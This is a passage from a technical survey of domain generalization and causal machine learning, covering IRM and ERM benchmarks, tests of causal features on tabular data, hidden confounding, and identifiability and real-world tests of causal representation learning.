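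Colored MNIST can reward invariance when the reversed environment is held out for testing, but there IRM clearly beats ERM only with oracle selection, which uses the test labels. This is expected when models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. The most common selection rule picks the model with the best validation accuracy in the training environments, which then tends to be one of the worst under shift. A fair test of IRM needs both a harmful shift and a selection rule that does not use the test labels, and DomainBed has no case in which IRM clearly wins under those terms.

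More varied training data can narrow the gap between a method's typical and worst-case accuracy. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes adding a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour mostly agreed with the label in the new environment, as it does in most of the others, the methods' worst-case accuracy stayed far below their typical accuracy. The gap was much smaller when colour mostly disagreed with the label, as it does in the reversed environment.

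Ordinary training also falls well short of what is achievable on other data sets with harmful correlations. The method in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, where the background is misleading, by 49.5 points on CelebA, a set of portraits, and by 6.6 points on Colored MNIST. Several older methods did worse than ERM, particularly those that force features to have the same distribution in every environment. The new method used some unlabelled images from the test environment, which IRM does not, so its success is not evidence for IRM. The results do show that a tie with ERM on PACS is a poor predictor of performance when the background is misleading.

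Benchmarks with accuracy on the line may contain such cases too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of images on which the trend reverses. They report that these groups sometimes make up more than half of the test set. A search for images that break a trend will always find a few, so the argument depends on how large the groups are and whether their images share something recognizable. The researchers say they do. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the assumption that standard training on very large data sets guarantees accurate performance in use.

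### Telling the model which environment it is in

Pooling and invariance both produce a single rule for all environments. Zhu and colleagues argue that a single rule is enough for most image benchmarks, where one classifier could label every picture correctly, and that ERM's good record comes mainly from such data. Under concept shift, which they call posterior drift, no single rule can be right in every environment.

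Suppose that half of all customers give five stars to products they call "very good" 90% of the time and four stars otherwise, while the other half give four stars 90% of the time and five stars otherwise. Across all customers, the two ratings are equally common for these products. A single rule for all customers is therefore wrong 50% of the time, and an invariance penalty cannot improve on that. A model that uses the customer's type is wrong only 10% of the time.

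Environment-informed ERM trains in the ordinary way but gives the model a description M of the environment along with the input, both in training and in use. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much this can help:

$$R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{informed}} \ge \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

The two risks are the lowest error rates possible without and with the description. Given the description, the most probable label must always be more probable than the second most probable by at least γ. Two descriptions drawn at random for the same input must lead to different predictions with a probability of at least ε. In the example, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5, so the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 20 percentage points, and the actual improvement is 40. If P(Y|X) is the same in all environments, the two risks are equal. A description can then help only a model too limited to find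 the best single rule.

The model's largest gain came on a data set of sentences that 1,481 people had rated for sentiment on a five-point scale, often disagreeing. Given each rater's age, home region and similar details, the model reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 49.1% for pooling and 48.1% for IRM. This accuracy may not carry over to new raters, because a profile detailed enough to identify one rater would help much more with people in the training data than with others.

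The Amazon reviews are a stricter test, because all 1,334 reviewers in the test set are new. Each reviewer's description consisted of 20 of their other reviews, without the ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. These gains are hardly larger than the variation between runs.

On PACS, where the description was a phrase such as "a pencil sketch", the gain was 1.4 points with a small version of the pretrained network DINOv2, 0.2 points with a large version, and zero with the large version of another network, CLIP. This fits the theory, since a single classifier can handle all four styles if it is flexible enough.

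DomainBed includes ARM, a method of the same family in which a second network summarizes a batch of unlabelled images from the current environment and passes the summary to the classifier. After training on the Colored MNIST environments where colour agrees with the label in 80% and 10% of cases, ARM scored 82.0% in the environment with 90% agreement. Any model that ignores colour is limited to 75%, so ARM must have used the summary to infer whether colour usually matched the label. When the environment with 10% agreement was held out instead, ARM scored 10.2%, because colour usually matched the label in both training environments.

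## Tests on tabular data with features chosen for causal reasons

When IRM fails to beat ordinary training on photographs, either causes predict no better than other features or the penalty failed to find them. Tabular data can help separate these explanations, because every column has a name and a person can pick out the likely causes by hand. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) picked out likely causes this way for 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and voting. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with natural shifts. The income task, for example, holds out New England for testing, and the voting task holds out the American South.

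### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences the feature. Their broader "arguably causal" set adds features that the target may also influence and features whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain. They sorted the features using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner.

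The diabetes task uses 25 features from an American health survey to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes. The environments are racial groups.

| Group | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, sex, marital status, having ever smoked 100 cigarettes |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 13 | Body mass index, income, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health and others |
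| Anticausal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, heart disease, health insurance, a recent cholesterol check |
| Other | 2 | State, year of the survey |

Obesity is a known risk factor, but the strict set leaves it out because insulin treatment can cause weight gain and a diagnosis may prompt people to change their diet. Because the strict set omits likely causes such as this, the broader set approximates the causal parents better. Even the broader set lacks age, a major risk factor that is not among the 25 features. The task therefore doesn't meet the worst-case theorem's assumption that the data include all the causal parents.

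For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and causal methods such as IRM. They tried 50 settings of each and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They trained 42,000 models for the main results and about 460,000 more for robustness checks and other comparisons.

Sorting features by hand also avoids the selection problem in DomainBed, where the usual rule could pick an IRM model that still relied on a spurious feature. Models trained on the causal set don't receive the other features, so no selection rule can pick one that relies on them.

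### Accuracy with and without the other features

In all 16 tasks, models trained on all features had the best accuracy, within error bars, both inside and outside the training environments. Some of these results could be ties, and some differences were small. In the diabetes task, accuracy outside the training environments varied by only about one percentage point between feature sets. The causal hypothesis predicts that models trained on only causal features will be more accurate outside the training environments, but they were not clearly more accurate in any task.

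The arguably causal set also did at least as well as the strict one in all 16 tasks, again allowing for error bars. In seven tasks, models trained on the strict set essentially predicted the majority label for everyone, which is perfectly invariant but does not distinguish between people.

Nastl and Hardt found no advantage for causal models in how much accuracy they lost when the environment changed, a measure on which a model might do better even if it starts from a lower level. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with the strict causal set. The strict set did better only for hospital mortality, where its models predicted the majority label. The drops with the arguably causal set and with all features were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

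Five tasks had anticausal features. Models that used only these features were no more accurate in the training environments than always predicting the majority label, and in two tasks they did extremely badly outside the training environments. Yet adding the anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy outside the training environments in all five.

Some features that are neither causes nor effects also helped, since such features can stand in for causes that the data do not record. When Nastl and Hardt removed features one at a time, accuracy on the income task fell without marital status or employer-provided insurance. They found no direct causal link from these features to income, but both carry information about a person's economic and social situation. Knowing the hospital helped in the sepsis task because hospitals serve populations with different risks.

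Nastl and Hardt tested five methods meant to find causes or invariant features automatically, including IRM and V-REx, on the eight tasks that had enough data from at least two training environments. None of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features on any of the eight tasks. Their accuracy usually fell between that of standard models trained on the strict set of features and that of standard models trained on the broader set. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found representations similar to these sets, or may have been weak predictors.

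Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of six tasks. This may partly be because the surveys are large. With more than 100,000 people, a test can detect even a slight change in a mechanism and so reject every subset of features. Two older algorithms, PC and FCI, infer causal relations from patterns of statistical independence. PC identified causes in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. Both classified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt classify it as an effect. PC also classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

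Nastl and Hardt then checked whether errors in how they sorted the features could explain the results. They removed single features from the causal set, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, ASSISTments, which involves predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning program. Accuracy at new schools improved when the skill the question tested was left out, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer. The distribution of skills differs greatly between schools, but Nastl and Hardt do not explain the effect. Their main conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.

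### Whether the tasks met the theory's premises

Nastl and Hardt argue that common tabular data rarely satisfy the premises of the worst-case theorem, though they do not claim to have refuted the theorem itself. They also argue that proponents of causal methods should now supply real data sets on which the methods succeed. They add that social scientists seldom expect causal effects to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

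Their simulations, which shifted the target, the features or the confounders by amounts from 0 to 10, agree with the theory about mild shifts. Using all the features gave the best accuracy except when a strong shift affected only the anticausal features, in which case the causal features did better.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the causal features in the real tasks were often less stable than the others. They examined the three tasks in which using all features had the largest advantage over using only causal ones: income, public health coverage and voting. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal or arguably causal showed large concept shift, including race and place of birth in the income task and age in the coverage task. Many of the other features showed almost none. A model that used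 all features could therefore use stable ones that the causal model lacked.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that these features were either wrongly labelled or subject to hidden confounding. A third possibility is that the relation between one cause and the target changed because another cause became more or less common. Place of birth, for instance, may predict income differently in two regions because immigrants in one have more schooling, even if birthplace and schooling together affect income in the same way in both. A large shift in one feature's relation to the target therefore does not prove that the full mechanism has changed.

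They also criticize Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether each feature was stable before including it. Such a check can use only the training environments, because using labels from the test environment would leak the answers being tested. Invariant causal prediction already performs such a check, and it found no usable causes in five of the six tasks. The criticism explains why the theorem did not apply, but it does not provide a better predictor for these data.

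To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated a target y with a causal feature x and a group of features r that they call non-causal:

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + N(0,1)$$

Training took place at s = 1. With s = 1 in the test data too, the model with all features predicted better. With s = −1, the model that used only x did. If x and r are independent and average zero, and bᵀr has variance v, the expected squared errors are

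$$\text{all features: } 1+(1-s)^2v \qquad\qquad x \text{ alone: } 1+s^2v$$

Dropping r therefore pays once s falls below one half. At s = −1, the errors are 1 + 4v and 1 + v.

The simulation illustrates the danger of an unstable feature, but it is a poor test of causation. In a structural causal model, r would be a cause of y because it appears in the equation that generates y. Reversing s would then change the target's mechanism, which is the one kind of change that causal methods are not meant to handle. The reversal would also favour dropping r whether or not r was a cause.

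### Hidden confounders and Simpson's paradox

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes the advantage of using all features rather than only causal ones to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. A state's economic policies, for example, may affect both household income and the chance of receiving food stamps. If the data do not record the policies, the relation between income and food stamps will vary from state to state.

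Their main illustration is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. The effect is easy to reproduce with a feature X, a target Y and a hidden confounder U:

$$X \leftarrow U + N_X \qquad Y \leftarrow X - 2U + N_Y$$

Suppose both noise terms have variance 1, and U is 0 throughout one training environment and 4 throughout another of equal size. Within each environment, Y rises by one for every unit of X. But the second environment has higher values of X and lower values of Y, so the best-fitting line through the pooled data has a slope of −0.6.

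In simulations of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary training, IRM, V-REx and Group DRO all learned a slope in the wrong direction. A linear regression that also used summary statistics of X in each environment, such as its mean, recovered the upward slope, because the mean of X carries information about U.

In the numerical example, M is the mean of X in the environment. The table compares the mean squared error of three rules in training and under two shifts.

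| Rule | Training | U rises to 8 | U stays at 0, another influence raises X by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled line: −0.8 − 0.6X | 4.2 | 9.3 | 55.4 |
| True effect of X: X − 4 | 17 | 145 | 17 |
| With the environment's mean: X − 2M | 1 | 1 | 65 |

The rule with the true slope does worst when the confounder U shifts, because it does not adjust for the change. Its error stays the same when something else raises X, which is the kind of intervention causal prediction is meant to withstand. The rule with M adjusts perfectly for the change in U but wrongly treats any other increase in X as a change in U. It also needs unlabelled cases from the new environment to calculate M, which strict domain generalization does not allow.

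A feature influenced by U can also stand in for it. In the simulations, adding such a feature reduced the error further, even though the feature was neither a cause nor an effect of the target. This could explain why marital status and insurance helped predict income.

The general theorem that Reddy and colleagues offer in support is less secure than the example. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a representation φ(X), a prediction Ŷ and an environment label E, the theorem states that under hidden confounding

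$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi(X);Y\mid E) - I(\phi(X);Y\mid \hat Y)$$

In words, the information in the prediction equals what the features reveal about the target within environments, minus what the classifier leaves unused. For the case where X causes Y, the proof assumes that I(φ(X);E|Y) is at least I(φ(X);E), and that I(Y;E|φ(X)) is at most I(Y;E). But the rules of mutual information require that

$$I(\phi(X);E\mid Y) - I(\phi(X);E) = I(Y;E\mid\phi(X)) - I(Y;E)$$

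The assumptions make the left side zero or more and the right side zero or less, so both must be zero. The theorem therefore covers only a special case of hidden confounding.

The evidence for hidden confounders in the real data is also weak. Reddy and colleagues measured several kinds of shift in eight of the tabular tasks and took their joint presence as a sign of confounding, but a change in the target's mechanism could produce similar measurements. The 2025 version also reports concept shift between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven of the tasks, although the measure cannot exceed 1 bit for a target with two possible values.

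Their accuracy scores do not depend on these estimates. The next table shows average accuracy, in per cent, outside the training environments with Nastl and Hardt's feature sets.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
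| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the gain comes from moving from the strict set to the arguably causal one. For XGBoost, this adds 6.8 points, while including the remaining features adds only 0.3. Three of the five methods did slightly better without the remaining features, but small differences mean little because the scores are averages over random settings without tuning. The results suggest that the strict set did badly mainly because it left out likely causes. They only modestly support the claim that non-causal features help.

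After tuning on five tasks, IRM averaged 65.5% accuracy outside the training environments, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary neural network. On three of the five tasks, IRM's accuracy was the same to two decimal places in every repetition, which suggests that it gave everyone the same label. This may be a simpler explanation for its low scores than hidden confounding.

### One best classifier for every environment

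Nastl and Hardt propose a different explanation for why models that use all features do well. They argue that if every environment is a positive reweighting of every other, the classifier with the fewest errors in one environment also has the fewest in the rest. A positive reweighting makes some kinds of case more common and others rarer, but never adds or completely removes a kind. It would then make sense to approximate this classifier as closely as possible with all available features.

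The argument needs a further condition. Let w(x, y) be the factor by which cases with features x and label y become more or less common. The odds of label 1 against label 0 in the new environment are

$$\frac{P'(1\mid x)}{P'(0\mid x)} = \frac{w(x,1)}{w(x,0)}\cdot\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)}$$

If the weight depends only on the features, the first fraction is 1 and the best classifier stays the same. This is covariate shift, where even the worst-case theorem supports using all features.

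If the weight also depends on the label, the best classifier can change. In the earlier cough example, the share of ill people fell from half to 5%, which amounts to weighting the ill by 0.1 and the healthy by 1.9. Both weights are positive, but the odds that someone who coughs is ill fall from 9 to about 0.47, so the best classifier now labels that person healthy instead of ill.

The classifier would still predict well after this change if the features almost determined the label. When the chance of illness is 99.9%, the odds are 999, and the same weights reduce them only to about 53. In some of the tabular tasks, the features are much less predictive. In the tuned experiments by Reddy and colleagues, a neural network predicted hospital readmission with only 66% accuracy even in the training environments.

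For such tasks, the explanation requires something close to covariate shift. This may be more plausible with all features than with a few, because a larger set omits fewer influences on the target. Machlanski and colleagues noticed concept shifts in individual features, but these do not rule out something close to covariate shift, because the target's relation to one feature can change while its relation to all features together stays the same.

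### Two clinical cases

Nastl and Hardt name two medical problems where causal methods may have an advantage. The first concerns the risk of death from pneumonia. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 American hospitals to identify low-risk patients who might safely stay at home. They assumed that patients with a low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home.

Caruana and colleagues later pointed out that this may be false for people with asthma. Hospitals routinely sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A model trained on these records could therefore recommend home treatment for future asthmatic patients, even though those in the records had survived because of intensive care.

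The shift here is a change in treatment. The doctor needs to know P(death | do(home treatment)), but the records cover patients treated under the hospitals' existing policy. Restricting the model to causal features would not solve this, because asthma may well be a cause of death from pneumonia and would stay in the model. The model also has to represent the treatment. Schulam and Saria used the case to argue for causal models, but Nastl and Hardt describe it as a motivation for them, with no measured gain in accuracy.

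The other case, which has measurements, is the 2008 switch from the CareVue record system to MetaVision in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. The units' records form MIMIC-III, a widely used public database. To protect privacy, the database shifts each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018) warns that this hides changes in care and record-keeping from researchers.

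In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. They measured performance by AUROC, which for mortality is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5.

With the raw entries as features, a random forest's AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 for mortality and by 0.10 for long hospital stays. Nestor and colleagues then grouped the entries into clinical concepts defined by experts, so that different measurements of the same bodily quantity became one feature. This reduced the drops to 0.06 and 0.03, and it also worked better than automatic methods of preparing the features.

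The hospital changed how it recorded its patients, and Nestor and colleagues responded by describing patients in terms that did not depend on the software. Nastl and Hardt count this as support for causal modelling only if the clinical concepts reflect causal relationships. The remedy relied on expert knowledge of which entries meant the same thing. A model trained only on records from 2001 and 2002 could not have learned this about a system introduced in 2008. Nestor and colleagues did not separate causes from effects or penalize differences between environments.

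## Learning the causal variables themselves

The tabular studies relied on named features, which a photograph lacks, and nothing in invariant risk minimization makes the features a network learns correspond to particular things in the world. Causal representation learning has the more ambitious goal of recovering the hidden variables that produced the data, such as the positions of the objects in front of a camera, and the causal relations between them.

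Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out this aim. They treat an observation X, such as an image, as a function of hidden causal variables S, each of which has its own mechanism:

$$X = G(S_1,\dots,S_n) \qquad S_i \leftarrow f_i(\text{parents of } S_i,\ U_i)$$

The U terms are independent noise. The learner is given only X and must infer the hidden variables, which of them cause which, and how. Even if the learner succeeds, a model that uses these variables may not perform better under distribution shift.

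### Why the right variables should simplify a shift

Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize that a small change in the distribution usually comes from a change in only a few causal mechanisms, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. They therefore expect that a model with one part for each mechanism would have to relearn only a few parts. In their example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects average temperature in much the same way in both countries.

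Some made-up numbers show how this saves relearning. Measure altitude A and temperature T from their averages, in convenient units, and suppose that

$$A \leftarrow N_A \qquad T \leftarrow -A + N_T$$

where both noise terms have variance 1 in the first country. In the second country, altitudes vary less, with a variance of 0.25, and nothing else changes. One can describe each country's data in the causal direction, from altitude to temperature, or in the reverse direction.

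| Direction | Quantity | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Variance of A | 1 | 0.25 |
| Causal | Slope of T on A | −1 | −1 |
| Causal | Remaining variance of T | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | Variance of T | 2 | 1.25 |
| Reverse | Slope of A on T | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Reverse | Remaining variance of A | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The causal description needs one new number, and the reverse description needs three.

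Suppose nobody records altitude or temperature, and two instruments each respond to a mixture of them, with X₁ = 2A − 2T and X₂ = 2T − A. Between the countries, the variance of X₁ falls from 20 to 8, the variance of X₂ falls from 13 to 6.25, and their covariance goes from −16 to −7. All three statistics change, although only one mechanism has changed. Images are an extreme case. Schölkopf and colleagues show a robot finger that moves and makes a cube fall, which changes a few positions but many pixels.

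### Why observation alone is not enough

The simplest obstacle arises with two hidden variables z₁ and z₂ that are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1. Suppose they are the size and brightness of an object in a picture. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2} \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and Gaussian with variance 1. A program that draws pictures from size and brightness could instead take u₁ and u₂, rotate them back into size and brightness, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. Therefore, no number of pictures can show whether the hidden variables are size and brightness or two blends of them.

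If the mixing is linear, this problem arises only for Gaussian variables. Independent component analysis, which Comon formalized in 1994, can recover independent, non-Gaussian hidden variables from linear mixtures. With nonlinear mixing, the problem arises for any set of two or more independent variables with a joint density. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that infinitely many one-to-one transformations blend every variable in such a set into every other and leave the joint distribution unchanged.

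Such a transformation is easy to construct for two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, that are uniform between 0 and 1. It converts each variable to the Gaussian value with the same percentile, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts the results back to percentiles. The new variables are also independent and uniform. But if z₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.84 while z₂ stays at 0.5, both new variables move from 0.5 to 0.76.

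A representation is disentangled if changing one true factor changes only one of its coordinates. The theorem implies that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled observations alone, because two worlds with different hidden variables can produce identical data. A method may still succeed if its built-in biases happen to match the world, so Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods had suitable biases.

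They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven data sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. These networks compress each image into a few numbers and then reconstruct the image from them. The six methods in the study added different penalties, most of which push these numbers towards independence.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets the starting point of training. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting could outscore a run with a good one. The researchers also could not identify the good runs without knowing the true factors. Settings that had scored well on one data set did at least as well as a random choice on another data set in only 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement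 also changed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, reports that the measures do not always agree.

### What makes recovery possible

Extra information, such as pairs of observations from before and after a change, can rule out the wrong variables. If two pictures differ only in the size of an object, z₁ is the only causal variable that changes, but the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ both change. Requiring each pair to differ in only one coordinate of the learned representation therefore rules out the rotated variables.

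Time order can do the same. Suppose size changes slowly, so that its correlation with its own previous value is 0.9, and brightness changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. Each rotated variable then has a correlation of 0.5 with its own previous value and 0.4 with the previous value of the other. The true variables are the only pair that does not influence each other over time. (If both changed at the same speed, the rotation would again be invisible.)

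Pairs and time series both require linked observations, which are often unavailable. For example, measuring which genes are active in a cell usually destroys the cell, so it can't be measured again. Much of the theory therefore uses separate environments, each produced by an intervention on one hidden variable.

### A theorem for linear mixtures

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, proved a result of this kind. It needs three things:

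1. The hidden variables follow a linear structural causal model.
2. Each observed quantity is a weighted sum of the hidden variables. The weights are the same in every environment, and the sums together lose no information.
3. There is one environment without an intervention and, for each hidden variable, one with a perfect intervention on that variable alone.

A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and gives it new random values. The learner needs to know which data set each observation came from, but not which variable each intervention affected. Under these conditions, the data determine the hidden variables, the causal graph and the strength of each causal effect.

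The weather stations show how the proof works. (The equations and the mixing weights are those of an example by Squires and colleagues, who do not give the variables a meaning.) For Gaussian data, the probability density of an observation depends on a quantity Q, which is the sum of the squared noise terms, each divided by its variance. In the first country, the noise in temperature is T + A and the noise in altitude is A itself, so

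$$Q_0 = (T+A)^2 + A^2$$

The learner can estimate Q₀ from the data, but only as an expression in the instrument readings, 3.25X₁² + 8X₁X₂ + 5X₂². There are infinitely many ways to write this as a sum of two squares, which is the rotation problem again.

An intervention on one hidden variable replaces only one of the squares. In the second country, altitude has a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, so its square counts four times as much. Subtracting Q₀ leaves

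$$Q_1 - Q_0 = 3A^2 = 3(X_1+X_2)^2$$

The other square has cancelled out, so the learner can identify X₁ + X₂ as a hidden variable, up to its units. Because the difference is a single square, the learner can also infer that no other hidden variable causes this one.

In a third environment, suppose that heaters set each station's temperature at random, with variance 1, whatever its altitude. Then

$$Q_2 = T^2 + A^2 \qquad Q_2 - Q_0 = T^2 - (T+A)^2$$

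This difference contains two distinct squares, one for the new mechanism and one for the old, which shows that the variable affected by the intervention has a cause. To isolate that variable, the learner subtracts a multiple of the square it has already found, (X₁ + X₂)², from Q₂. Only one multiple leaves a perfect square, and it leaves

$$Q_2 - A^2 = T^2 = \left(\tfrac12 X_1 + X_2\right)^2$$

This is the temperature. Applying the same step to Q₀ leaves (T + A)², where T + A is the noise in the original temperature equation, so the step recovers T = −A + noise. With more hidden variables, the procedure first finds those that have no causes, then repeatedly finds those whose causes it has already found.

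The learner cannot tell from the data that one variable is an altitude and the other a temperature, so it recovers unnamed variables in an arbitrary order. It also cannot determine their units. If the heaters had given temperature a variance of 4, the last step would have produced T²/4, and the learner could not have told whether the variable was T or half of T. These ambiguities are harmless for most purposes.

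Leaving out an intervention is more serious. Without the heaters, the data fit equally well if the hidden variables are altitude and T + A, the temperature a station would have at average altitude. These two are independent, so the causal arrow from altitude disappears. Squires and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the theorem requires an intervention on every hidden variable.

The interventions must also be perfect. If the heaters had only halved the effect of altitude, the last step would have yielded (T + ½A)², and the learner could have mistaken T + ½A for the hidden variable. Squires and colleagues show that such soft interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence, still reveal which variables are upstream of which.

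In simulations with five hidden and ten observed variables, the errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. Squires and colleagues also used measurements of gene activity in 90,000 lung cancer cells with different mutations of one gene. They fitted a model to these data, and their method recovered that model from data simulated with it. Because the effects were weaker than in the first simulations, they used samples of 1 million to 100 million. They acknowledge that not every drug changes only one mechanism in a cell, and suggest selecting the ones that do.

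Later theorems relax some conditions and tighten others. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) allows nonlinear mixing but keeps the relations between hidden variables linear. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) lets both the mixing and the relations take any form. For two hidden variables, its guarantee requires data collected without intervention, one perfect intervention on each variable, and a condition that rules out exceptional coincidences. For more than two, it requires two different perfect interventions on each variable, which means ten interventional environments for five variables.

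*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) does not require perfect interventions, but it makes a stronger assumption that the effects of an intervention stay detectable after mixing. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows interventions on several variables at once but requires linear mixing, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

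### A test on a real device

These theorems describe what a learner could work out from unlimited data that meet the assumptions. Researchers usually test the resulting methods on data simulated to fit the same assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical device whose true causes they controlled.

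The device is a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end and a camera at the other. Two polarizers sit between the source and the camera. These are filters whose combined effect on the light depends on their relative angle. The five causes are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers. The observations are the camera's images and the readings of several sensors.

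The test favoured the methods in two ways. First, a computer set the five causes, so the researchers could make the relations between them fit each method's assumptions exactly. Only the step from causes to observations was outside their control. Second, the images contained the necessary information, since an ordinary network trained with the true values as labels could reliably recover all five causes from new images.

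Gamella and colleagues chose three methods, one for each kind of extra information:

- Contrastive causal representation learning, from the 2023 work on nonlinear mixing, uses interventions. It received 10,000 images from each of six environments, one without an intervention and one for each cause.
- A method by Yao and colleagues (2024) uses several views, meaning sets of measurements that share some of their causes, and tries to recover what they share.
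- CITRIS, by Lippe and colleagues (2022), uses a time series together with a record of which cause the experimenter changed at each step.

They ran each method from five random starting points, on both the real data and noise-free data from a simulator of the device. The table shows the average scores of the first and third methods.

| Method | Measure | Ideal | Real device | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
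| Contrastive | Correlation between recovered and true causes | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | Errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | Average match (R²) with the right cause | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest match (R²) with a wrong cause | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulator and failed on the real device. Five causes form only ten pairs, so 7.6 errors mean that the learned graph has little in common with the true one, and the five runs produced very different graphs. The two data sets differ mainly in noise, because the real light source flickers and the real sensors are imprecise. The method assumes that the same causes always produce the same image. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes it hard for the method to detect the interventions it relies on.

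The multiview method recovered the three colours from the images and a set of light sensors. It failed to recover the polarizer angles from the images and an angle sensor, which should have been easier because the sensor's reading is almost exactly the angle. The part of the network that processed the sensor learned the angle, but the part that processed the images did not. A network of the same design could learn the angles from the images when given them as labels, so the training objective probably caused the failure. Results on the simulator were similar.

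CITRIS failed on both data sets, so noise cannot be the main reason. Gamella and colleagues could not explain the failure. They left out an additional check that the original work used to choose among trained models, because it requires the true causes, which would be unavailable in practice. Oracle selection in DomainBed also relied on information that would be unavailable in practice.

Gamella and colleagues used the original code where possible, reproduced earlier synthetic experiments and searched widely over settings, but they can't rule out that a different network or more data would have helped the second and third methods. They also tested only one method of each kind. Still, the device is far simpler than a street or a hospital, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to find the causes in either place.

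Few tests of this kind exist, because they require data that are both realistic and fully understood. *CausalVerse* (2025) tries to provide both with detailed simulated images and videos whose true variables are available. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses these simulations for its experiments, on the grounds that the true causal factors are difficult to obtain for real data.

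### Whether disentangled variables help with new combinations

The failures on the optical device were failures to recover the right variables. To test whether having those variables would help a learner, researchers can supply them directly. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) did this in one of the experiments in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. They trained networks to draw simple shapes and left some combinations of factors out of the training data.

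| What was missing in training | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination of all factors | Small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner | Success |
| Every image that combines certain values of two factors | Squares in the right half of the picture | Failure |
| A range of values of one factor | Any shape in the right half | Failure |

The second case matters most because the training images had squares on the left and other shapes on the right, so a network that represented shape and position separately should have been able to produce a square on the right. None could, regardless of how disentangled they were. Highly disentangled networks produced the most similar shape that had appeared on the right in training, while entangled ones tended to produce a blob in the correct place.

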